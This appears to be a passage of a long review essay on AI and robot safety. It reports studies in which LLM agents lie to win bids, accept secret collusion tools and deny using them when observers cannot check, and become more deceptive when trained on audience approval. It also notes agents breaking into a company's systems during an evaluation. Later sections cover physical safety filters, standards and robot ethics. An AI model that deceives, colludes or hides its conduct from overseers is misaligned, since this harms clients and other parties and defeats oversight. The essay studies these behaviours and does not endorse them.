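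The study proposes no defence, but one of its tests resembles a mitigation. Before some agents revised their own instructions, Ying and colleagues told them not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. These agents lied in about 40% of turns, whereas Gemini and Qwen reached 82% when they revised freely. Gemini still won every contest after this advice. But Gemini and Kimi also made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after free revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. However, they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, which suggests that the agents lied in fewer turns but told more lies in each. The agents also had conflicting instructions, because the test permitted deception.

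Under the same permission, strategies from one scenario carried over to nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won all the new contests after Ying and colleagues encouraged them to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after the honesty advice. Unrevised agents won 11% to 22%. Deception may have carried over better because a bidder willing to lie can promise whatever a client requests, without being limited to what it can actually do.

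### Secret alliances

Besides lying for their own benefit, as a bidder does, agents can collude against others. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language models a means of colluding and recorded whether they accepted it. One setting was Liar's Bar, a four-player card game. A player puts down one to three cards face down and claims that they all match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers. The experimenters did not treat bluffing as misconduct because it is part of the game.

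They instead offered a player one of two secret tools. One was a private message channel with a partner the player chose. The other was a strategic hint that only the two partners saw, such as to let each other's bluffs pass. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The player could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

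Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. Claude's refusal could block many alliances because other models often chose it as their partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint, but only 3% of the alliances it proposed for the hint took effect.

To see what acceptance led to, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, play whole series of games. In Liar's Bar, partners challenged 98% of the time before they had a private channel and 31% of the time once they had one. Their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. About three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Nobody had dictated those messages, but the hint tool recommended such pacts.

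The other setting, Cleanup, is based on the sequential social dilemmas. Players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps. Once two players had a private channel, the other two players' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3 per game, while the partners' average did not change significantly. These results come from three runs per condition, and games within a run are not independent, so Zeng and Rudzicz treat their statistical tests as exploratory.

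In one control, the experimenters removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. All eight models with publicly available weights behaved as before. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint dropped from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. In another control, the models were offered fair tools that were open to everybody. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these, so it was not refusing all tools, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair ones too.

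The wording of the offer affected acceptance most. When the offer no longer called the tool unfair or used hostile language about the other players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90%. Both models were far less willing to accept harmless tools described in the same neutral style, so general compliance does not explain the change. Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the comparison with four newer models, making 50 offers for each combination of model, tool and wording.

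| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The newer models refused more of the openly unfair offers than most of the older ones had, but their refusals were just as fragile. Someone recruiting an agent into a scheme would have no reason to tell it the scheme was unfair.

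Adding an ethical warning to the offer came closest to a mitigation. It reduced the larger models' acceptance rates to between 0% and 16%, but three of the four small models still accepted more than half the time. The warning is useful if the system's owner can add it, but an attacker would leave it out.

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether the newer models would admit to having accepted a neutrally worded offer. They continued 114 recorded acceptances under four conditions each, asking the model to state in a public report whether it had accepted the tool, without instructing it to hide anything. The models denied accepting the tool in 72 of the 456 cases, and in 65 of those they also kept it. Nearly all of the denials came when the observer could see the model's report but not the record. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time the observer lacked the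 record, but it usually denied accepting fair tools as well, so it cannot have been solely trying to conceal collusion. The two OpenAI models denied accepting collusive tools but never fair ones.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win, whereas the bidding and card-game experiments left the models' weights unchanged. Their study is therefore the closest counterpart to Gathering. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events. The model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, picked the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write the version the majority chose. In one variant, called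 text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

The readers saw only the messages and had no product description, biography or news article to check them against, so a false claim could win votes without penalty. GPT-4o later compared new messages with the source material to look for falsehoods and other problems. El and Zou report that misconduct increased even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

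The table shows results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that misrepresented the product (in the sales task) or contained disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Gain in wins | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
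| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it is. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama without text feedback and the deception figure from Llama with it. Without text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The election figures also combine results from both models. All these percentages are relative increases on low rates, so the 14.0% rise is from 2.3 to 2.6 misleading pitches per hundred.

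There were 1,024 test items per task. If the model wrote one message for each, Qwen's false sales pitches rose from about 9 to about 13, which could easily be due to chance. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to about 49, which is more than ordinary variation would explain. Across both training methods and all five kinds of misconduct that El and Zou measured, 18 of 20 comparisons showed an increase. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate under both methods. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly won more often. Training for approval tended to increase falsehood in these experiments, but a model could sometimes win more approval without becoming less accurate.

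In one test, human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to appeal to GPT-4o-mini. It does not show that the false claims persuaded people, since a trained pitch could be better in many other ways.

### Are the models only playing a part?

A sceptic can object that the language models are role-playing. Their training data include many stories about card sharps and smooth-talking salesmen, so a model told that it is a bidder or a player in Liar's Bar may write what such a character would write. This may reveal little about how it would treat a real client. Three findings fit this view. The wording of the secret-tool offers affected whether models accepted them, some models accepted less often once the instruction to maximise points was removed, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused every secret tool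 when the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one that could not inspect its decision.

The controls in the two studies of untrained models do not rule out this objection. In the bidding contest, agents that revised freely or with honesty guidance correctly identified all of their own deceptive claims when asked to assess themselves. This makes honest error unlikely, but a model playing a role would also know which of its claims were false. Zeng and Rudzicz's controls show that acceptance did not always depend on an order to win or on a general readiness to accept any offer. But the model was still in a card game with players who lied, and a model playing the part of a cheat would also deny cheating only when nobody could check.

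El and Zou's experiment gives a better answer because they compared each model's behavior on the same task before and after training. The task may prompt a model to act like a pushy salesman, but it would do so both times, so role-play alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps training made the model better at playing that part, but in that case competition still changed its behavior. The agents in Gathering and in the 60,000-agent ecology had no human text to imitate, and they still learned or evolved to attack.

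Another reply is that role-play can do as much damage as any other kind of deception. A false bid that wins contracts still functions as deception. A client who hires the junior developer on a false promise to finish in 14 days will miss the launch whether or not the model was playing a character. The effects also don't always stay inside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

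The objection still matters because the choice of remedy depends on why a model lies. If it lies to play a role that the prompt suggests, a different prompt may stop it, as the ethical warnings did for most of the larger models. If it lies because its training rewarded falsehood, telling it to be truthful may not be enough, as it wasn't for El and Zou's models, and a designer would have to change what the training rewards.

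The design of both studies is a good reason not to read their rates as forecasts. Ying and colleagues designed their scenarios so that neither bidder fully met the client's needs, and they acknowledge that their arena may miss the long-term effects of reputation. The client in their study and the readers in El and Zou's could not check claims before choosing. Neither study tested whether the models would become more honest with an audience that could remember who had misled it.

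## The case for fixed physical limits

Safety engineers put a separate device between the controller and the motors instead of trying to predict what selection or reward will do to the controller. The device slows or stops the robot when a person is too close, or caps how hard the robot can hit anything. Because the device is separate, its limit stays the same whether the controller has become helpful, deceptive or aggressive.

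Fixed physical limits have a practical advantage over studying the controller, because engineers can test a speed limit on one robot body and then combine it with any controller for that body. Tests on a few of the Lausanne robots, by contrast, could have misled a designer about the rest. A robot doesn't have to interpret a speed limit the way it would have to interpret a verbal rule against harming people. The limit also applies to every movement, whereas a collision budget during training only shapes what the robot tends to do.

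### Distance and force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a formerly separate document with guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). An engineer can use this guidance either to keep a moving robot away from people or to make contact harmless.

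Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before a person can reach it. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that factories usually do this with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when somebody breaks one. A robot that tracks people continuously can let them come closer, because it can calculate how much room it needs to stop.

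Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a person and needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. Engineers commonly assume that people move at up to 1.6 m/s, so the person could cover 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.10 m before it starts to brake and 0.15 m while braking. It must therefore begin to stop when the person is at least 0.89 m away, plus an allowance for sensor error. At half the speed and with half the braking time, the distance before that allowance would fall to 0.49 m.

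Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. A moving part with a mass of 10 kg carries 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s. Whether an impact is safe depends on which part of the body is hit and whether the person can move away. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which the safe force was up to 20 times higher for a person who could move freely than for one the robot had clamped against something. They also point out that a robot that stops once it detects contact reacts too late to reduce the first peak of force much, so it has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

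The limits in a standard can be wrong, and fixing them prevents learning from correcting them as well as from weakening them. Thumm and colleagues criticise the final draft of the 2025 standard for estimating the mass behind an impact as half the robot's total mass, which other researchers had shown to be incorrect. The draft also treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, although a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed. Its limits for clamping are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp edges.

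### Slowing down with a barrier function

A light curtain either lets the robot run or stops it. A barrier function can slow it gradually. It is a formula, h, that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that must stay 0.5 m from a person, with D as the distance between them in metres,

h = D − 0.5.

The engineer then requires that h never fall faster than in proportion to its own size:

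dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α determines how late the robot may leave its braking. With α set to 1 per second and a person who stands still, h falls at exactly the robot's approach speed v, so the requirement becomes

v ≤ D − 0.5.

The robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 m away, at up to 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m, and not at all from 0.5 m. If it starts 2 m away and always drives as fast as the rule permits, the distance in metres after t seconds is 0.5 + 1.5e⁻ᵗ. The distance is 1.05 m after one second and 0.57 m after three, and it never quite reaches 0.5 m.

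A safety filter applies this rule to the controller's commands. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) describes such a filter as a module that modifies the controller's action only when needed. If the controller commands u₀, the filter usually picks the permitted command u that minimizes |u − u₀|². The filter leaves a command to approach at 1 m/s unchanged when the person is 2 m away, but cuts it to 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m. If the robot is driving past the person at an angle, the filter reduces only the part of its velocity that points towards the person. The calculation doesn't depend on why the controller issued the command, so the same limits apply to a robot that has learned to shove its rivals as to any other.

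The result is different if the person moves. When somebody walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes at v + 1.6, and the rule becomes

v ≤ D − 2.1.

At 2 m this gives −0.1, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s. At 0.7 m it has to back away at 1.4 m/s. If it can reverse at no more than 1 m/s, it can obey the rule only until the person is 1.1 m away. After that the gap closes at 0.6 m/s, and the person reaches the 0.5 m limit one second later. A wall behind the robot could make this happen sooner.

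A filter that wrongly assumes the person is standing still does worse. It lets the robot set off at 1.5 m/s from 2 m away, and the two are 0.5 m apart after about 0.7 seconds. The rule has at least stopped the robot by then, so the person walks up to a stationary machine. But to follow the rule, the robot would initially have to brake at 3.1 m/s², about twice as hard as if the person stood still. The mathematical guarantee therefore holds only if people move as the engineer assumed and the robot has the brakes and space to respond.

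### Many robots

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt applied barrier functions to teams of robots in *Safety barrier certificates for collisions-free multirobot systems* (2017). Each pair of robots has its own barrier function, which both robots can affect. If A and B are 2 m apart, driving straight at each other, and must stay 0.5 m apart, then with α at 1 per second their speeds may total at most 1.5 m/s. They can split this limit equally, at 0.75 m/s each, which lets each robot run its own filter without negotiating. Robots with different capabilities may need a different split. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) adapts the method to such teams and supports it with simulations and experiments.

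Sharing responsibility fails if one side doesn't do its part. If A approaches at 2 m/s without a filter, B has to retreat at 0.5 m/s to keep the rule. *Can I join you?* (2026) covers a similar case, in which a person steers one humanoid robot by remote control and the others reposition themselves around it. The filter can correct only the autonomous robots, and at each update it treats the steered robot as if it would stay where it was last seen. The study therefore calls the filter a safety intervention and does not claim that it is guaranteed to prevent collisions.

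Unequal responsibility could also reward aggression. If B's filter makes it retreat from anything that approaches, an unfiltered A can drive B away from a charger without contact, and selection on individual scores would favour robots that did this. Giving every robot the same filter would remove this advantage but might make blocking easier, because the filters would keep all other robots at least 0.5 m from one parked at the charger.

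Filters can also leave robots stuck when none of them is competing. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor may each stop at the minimum distance and stay there, since neither can reach its goal without first coming closer. In the 2016 study, deadlocked robots remain safe but don't finish their tasks. Later papers study deadlock itself, including *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019). *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) gives each robot an indicator that detects deadlock, so that the robot manoeuvres to resolve it only when necessary.

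In a crowd, the rules can contradict each other. For example, a robot in a corridor with a person 1 m away on each side, both walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, would have to retreat from each of them at 1.1 m/s, which is impossible. The 2016 study uses a type of barrier function that pulls robots back towards safety after a violation. This is a sensible fallback, but it no longer guarantees that violations won't happen.

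### Shielding a learning robot

A barrier function limits how fast a robot may approach danger at each moment. A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks any that could be unsafe. *Safe reinforcement learning via shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) introduced shields for agents that learn from rewards.

Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield, designed for robot arms, shows how this can work beside people. In each control cycle, the shield adds a complete braking manoeuvre to the end of the learner's next movement. It then calculates everywhere the arm could be until it has stopped, and everywhere a person's body could reach in that time. In the original version, which they build on, the arm makes the movement only if those regions don't overlap. Otherwise it follows the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed the check. The arm starts from a standstill and every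 accepted movement comes with a verified way to stop, so a safe option is always available.

That version is too restrictive for some jobs, such as handing somebody a tool, because the arm must stop before every contact. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a simulator for training robots to work with people, therefore offers a second mode in which the arm slows to 5 mm/s before it touches anyone. Thumm and colleagues' 2024 version calculates whether the arm could clamp the person or only bump into them, and allows contact if the arm's energy is below the injury threshold for that part of the body. They report that the robot was considerably faster than with earlier methods and stayed within the contact limits.

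Learners can train with a shield in place, both in simulation and in the real world, so the shield can protect people during the random trial and error of early training, before the learner has learned to act safely. The learner then optimises its reward using only the movements the shield allows. This protection still depends on knowing where the person is. Thumm and colleagues assume that errors and delays in measuring the person's position have known bounds, and they used a motion-tracking system in their experiments. They say that laser scanners or depth cameras could do the same job, but a robot in a cluttered house may have a poorer view.

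### Tests on physical humanoids

Researchers have recently tried safety filters on humanoid robots, which are harder to protect because so many of their parts can hit something. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a user commanded a real humanoid to move its right hand towards an obstacle. The filter left an adjustable extra margin for errors in the robot's model and movements. In one series, it diverted the hand and did so again in three repetitions without a collision.

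In a separate series of three trials, the barrier value fell below zero every time, and the shapes that the controller used to represent the hand and the obstacle overlapped by up to 8 cm. According to the study, the filter can ensure safety with an appropriate choice of ε. That is a reasonable conclusion from the four successful runs, but they are a small sample, and 8 cm is a large error for a hand working beside a person. Someone also has to find the right ε before the robot works near people.

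Many such tests make the problem easier by supplying the positions of obstacles. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares several. In 2025, Chen and colleagues filtered a person's commands to a Unitree G1 humanoid, using an Apple Vision Pro headset to locate obstacles. Morton and colleagues tested their filter, ConstrainedMimic, on a G1 in 2026 and assumed the layout of the surroundings was already known. The electrical switching study instead located obstacles with a depth camera on the robot. Its filter had to ignore the object the operator selected, because the robot can't operate a switch it must avoid. But if the vision system mistook a person's hand for part of the switch, the filter would no longer keep the robot away from the hand.

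### Machines that fall when they lose power

The usual last resort in machine safety is to cut the power. An industrial arm then brakes to a standstill, but a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto somebody. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap. To stay safe, the humanoid has to keep balancing, which requires power and a working controller.

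Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, built a test cell measuring about 3 by 1.5 metres, in which a Unitree G1 picked up and put down a one-inch cube. A light curtain guarded the open side. If somebody crossed it, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stand still. Safety engineers can calculate how often the conventional parts of such a system will fail. In a Siemens reference design, the emergency-stop button and the electronics that process its signal together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Ding and colleagues could not give such a figure for the humanoid's own response. The stop command reached an onboard computer without a safety rating, which passed it to the balance controller.

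If a humanoid has learned to balance, its emergency stop depends on a learned skill, which is a serious problem for the engineer's case. Ding and colleagues mention another group's neural monitor, which predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. But the monitor outputs a probability, not a guarantee that an inspector could certify.

Standards for these machines are still incomplete. The engineering association IEEE (2025) concluded that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable at rest. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing robots, and that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes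 part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. China may be ahead, since the trade site Robot Today, in *Standards and Regulations*, describes it as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids.

Manufacturers also cannot simply apply the factory rules to home robots, because the first part of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A different standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, and ISO is revising it.

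### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* records that a correction moved the date from 14 January within days of the regulation's publication. The regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy.

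The control system of such a machine must not make it act outside its "defined task and movement space". If software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the data must remain available for one year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Before selling the machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

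These provisions come close to writing the engineer's fixed limit into law, but they don't ban learned safety devices. The regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components that rely on self-evolving machine learning, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of them. The testing company Intertek argues in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* that a model can count as self-evolving even if its parameters no longer change after deployment. On that reading, the requirement might cover a network that evolved in simulation and was then installed in a robot unchanged.

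The regulation normally requires the power to a machine's actuators to be off once it has stopped. It makes an exception when the work requires a stop under power, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stop. A standing humanoid would probably need that exception.

An amendment in July 2026 did not change the 2027 date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them there through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect will depend on what that legislation contains. The British government expects few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present, according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment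 of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

### Harm that a distance sensor cannot detect

The main objection to physical limits is that much of the competition in the earlier experiments would not trigger them. A robot can darken its lamp near food without breaking a speed limit. A robot that occupies a charger all day stays still, so a force sensor would register nothing. Physical limits also don't apply to a language model that wins a contract with a false bid, because it has no body.

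People who study robots in homes make similar complaints. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's argument that the proposed revision of ISO 13482 covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, includes emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. The Machinery Regulation goes a little further with two requirements, though neither includes a numerical limit that an engineer could enforce. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, and its designers must consider the psychological stress of working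 with it.

Safety engineers can reply that physical limits are for the gravest and least reversible harm. A robot that loses its turn at the charger can recharge later, but nobody can undo a crushed hand. Injuries from moving machines depend on a few physical quantities, such as speed, force and distance, which engineers can limit without knowing what strategy a robot has learned. This is a strong argument for putting such limits on any robot that moves near people, but it is weaker when the harm is indirect. For example, a hospital robot that kept another from charging could delay a patient's medicine without touching anyone.

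Engineers could also fix other quantities. A charger could disconnect each robot after an hour, and a designer could wire a robot's lamp directly to its food sensor so that no mutation could darken it. Like a speed cap, these limits would be fixed, and each would prevent the behaviour it was designed to stop. But the designer would first have to realise that the lamp or the charger mattered. People knew that fast, heavy machines were dangerous long before they built robots, but the Lausanne experimenters did not know that robots would hide food until they saw it happen.

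## The case for built-in rules of conduct

A charger that cuts each robot off after an hour prevents one kind of hoarding, but only because its designer foresaw it. Machine ethicists would give the robot a general rule against harming people and a way to work out when the rule applies. A robot can harm somebody by pointing her to the wrong exit or by using the last charged battery on a hospital ward, and neither act involves unusual speed or force. To recognise harms like these, the robot needs a model of the person, what she needs and what will happen to her if it acts. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, argues that safe and ethical autonomous robots may be impossible without such a model.

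### Asimov's laws

The idea of building rules of conduct into robots comes from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, robots obey three laws. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. A robot called Speedy circles a pool on Mercury because it has been ordered to go there but must also protect itself from the danger nearby. It stops only when a man deliberately puts himself in danger, because the first law overrides the other two.

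Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote roboticists' 2009 explanation of why they could not build Asimov's laws into a machine: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" The laws are also hard to apply. A robot can obey a speed limit by comparing a sensor reading with a number, but no sensor measures harm. The robot has to detect that somebody is there, predict what each possible action would do to that person, and rate the result. Because the first law also covers inaction, it has to do the same for dangers it didn't create. A robot could also read the law too literally, as in Sermanet and colleagues' example of one that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure a human being.

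### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot that could detect, predict and rate one kind of harm, falling into a hole. Its "consequence engine" is a simulator of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside the ordinary controller and can override it. The engine starts from the current position and heading of the robot and of everyone nearby. It simulates each action the robot could take next and rates the danger to the robot and to the person separately, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The paper's example is a robot and a person who are both approaching a hole.

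| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person, who doesn't fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

The robot then applies a rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ between actions, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and accepts a minor collision.

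Even a rule this short leaves the designer with decisions to make. Suppose the person is standing still on the right, in no danger unless the robot bumps into her. Her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. They still differ, so the rule permits any action that scores 0 for her, including driving straight into the hole. The designer would have to use the robot's own score to break the tie. The designer would also have to decide whether the rule can override a safety filter, because a filter that kept the robot half a metre from people would block the bump that saves her when she is in danger.

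The engine judges actions only by their results. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, this is a practical choice because a simulation can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. A laptop ran the simulations, and an overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions. The laptop simulated events about 600 times faster than real time and restarted every half second, so each round gave it about 300 simulated seconds to divide among the possible actions. It could test 30 actions if it simulated 10 seconds of each.

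By the same arithmetic, looking a minute ahead would have left time to simulate only five actions, and simulating a single action an hour ahead would have taken six seconds. A faster computer would help, but the engine also assumed that everyone else would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. Frequent updates correct for this when a hole is a few seconds away, but they can't help the engine predict who will need the charger this afternoon, so it suits immediate physical dangers much better than hoarding.

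### One robot in danger, then two

In the experiments, another e-puck stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, which was a marked-off square of floor. When the ethical robot was alone, it steered round the hole in every run. In every run where the stand-in headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its route, made the stand-in turn away by driving into its path, and then continued to its own destination.

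Winfield and colleagues then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. In 16 runs the ethical robot saved one stand-in, in 3 it saved both, and in 14 it saved neither, although it had time to save one. In the failures it started towards one stand-in, turned towards the other, and then had too little time to reach either. The engine kept no record of its last decision, so every half second it chose again between two nearly equal dangers. Many of the successes depended on luck, such as a small difference in starting position or timing that led the engine to detect one danger first.

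The experimenters could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but deliberately left it out because they thought ethicists should decide it. That is reasonable for a choice between a child and an adult, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the robot undecided between two identical stand-ins, because hardly any moral theory prefers saving nobody to saving one at random. The robot would need to remember its choice and keep to it unless the other danger became clearly greater, since choosing again at random every half second would leave it switching between the two.

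### Turning a helpful robot against its user

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little it takes to turn such a robot against the person it helps. They imagine a robot assistant that can see which cup hides the ball in a swindler's shell game. In their laboratory version, two 60 cm tall Nao humanoids moved about an arena with two buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One Nao played the person and the other played the assistant, and only the assistant knew which button was correct.

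About once a second the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each one. It then gave each of them a score based on d, the distance in metres between its final position and the incorrect button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

A robot that ends up on the incorrect button scores 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores more than 0.99. The assistant carried out the action with the highest overall value, as long as the best and worst values differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that calculates the overall value.

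| Assistant | Overall value | If the "person" heads for the correct button | If the "person" heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The person's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes there itself and blocks the way | Goes to the correct one itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Points to the incorrect one | Does nothing |

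Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the results are unsurprising. They had programmed the stand-in to go wherever the assistant pointed, so the assistant's predictions about pointing were bound to be right. Still, the experiments show concretely that a robot able to work out what would help someone can also work out what would hurt her. In this program, the code for the two behaviors differs only by a minus sign.

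The aggressive assistant also gained nothing by misleading its partner. Selection on individual scores would tend to remove such a habit, but an engineer can program it in.

### Can engineering prevent misuse?

In a preprint on these experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) advocated ethical robots but argued that preventing their misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires legislation. In the published version, they doubted whether engineers should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, at all.

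Vanderelst and Winfield worry that a manufacturer might secretly program robots to exploit their users, or that an owner or technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers might also alter the rules of a whole fleet of cars and turn the cars into weapons. They suggest removing adjustable ethics settings, encrypting the rules and having each robot check them against a secure server. They doubt that this would stop determined attackers, who could steal the encryption keys.

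The 2016 conclusion is sound, but the experiments do little to support it because they didn't test any security measures. Whoever controls a robot's software can change what it pursues, and a manufacturer can remove any safeguard it installed. Engineering can still make misuse harder and limit the damage. For example, a separate speed limit would stop the aggressive assistant from ramming anyone, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from pointing at the wrong button.

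Vanderelst and Winfield's 2018 conclusion is less convincing. They argue that explicit rules give an attacker one small target, and that a robot without them is much harder to turn into a weapon. This made sense when a robot had a model of people only because somebody had added it for ethical reasons. But a robot run by a language model can already predict a good deal about how people will react, so leaving out the rules would remove the safeguard and keep the ability that makes misuse dangerous.

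### Robot constitutions

Language models also offer a way to give robots rules in English, which roboticists couldn't program. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the operator places at the start of the model's instructions. The rules can express duties as well as consequences. One that Sermanet and colleagues generated forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Others cover harms that a distance sensor would miss, such as manipulating people or failing to respect their property.

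Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated most of their rules automatically. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. A model that handles both images and text suggested a dangerous change, such as a chainsaw on the table or a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The first model then described situations that fitted the new picture, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and proposed rules against the bad ones. In a separate procedure, a model amended the rules by repeatedly generating a case in which a rule would give the wrong result and rewriting the rule to cover it. Amended in this way, Asimov's first law requires the robot to minimise harm, which would let it perform the surgery.

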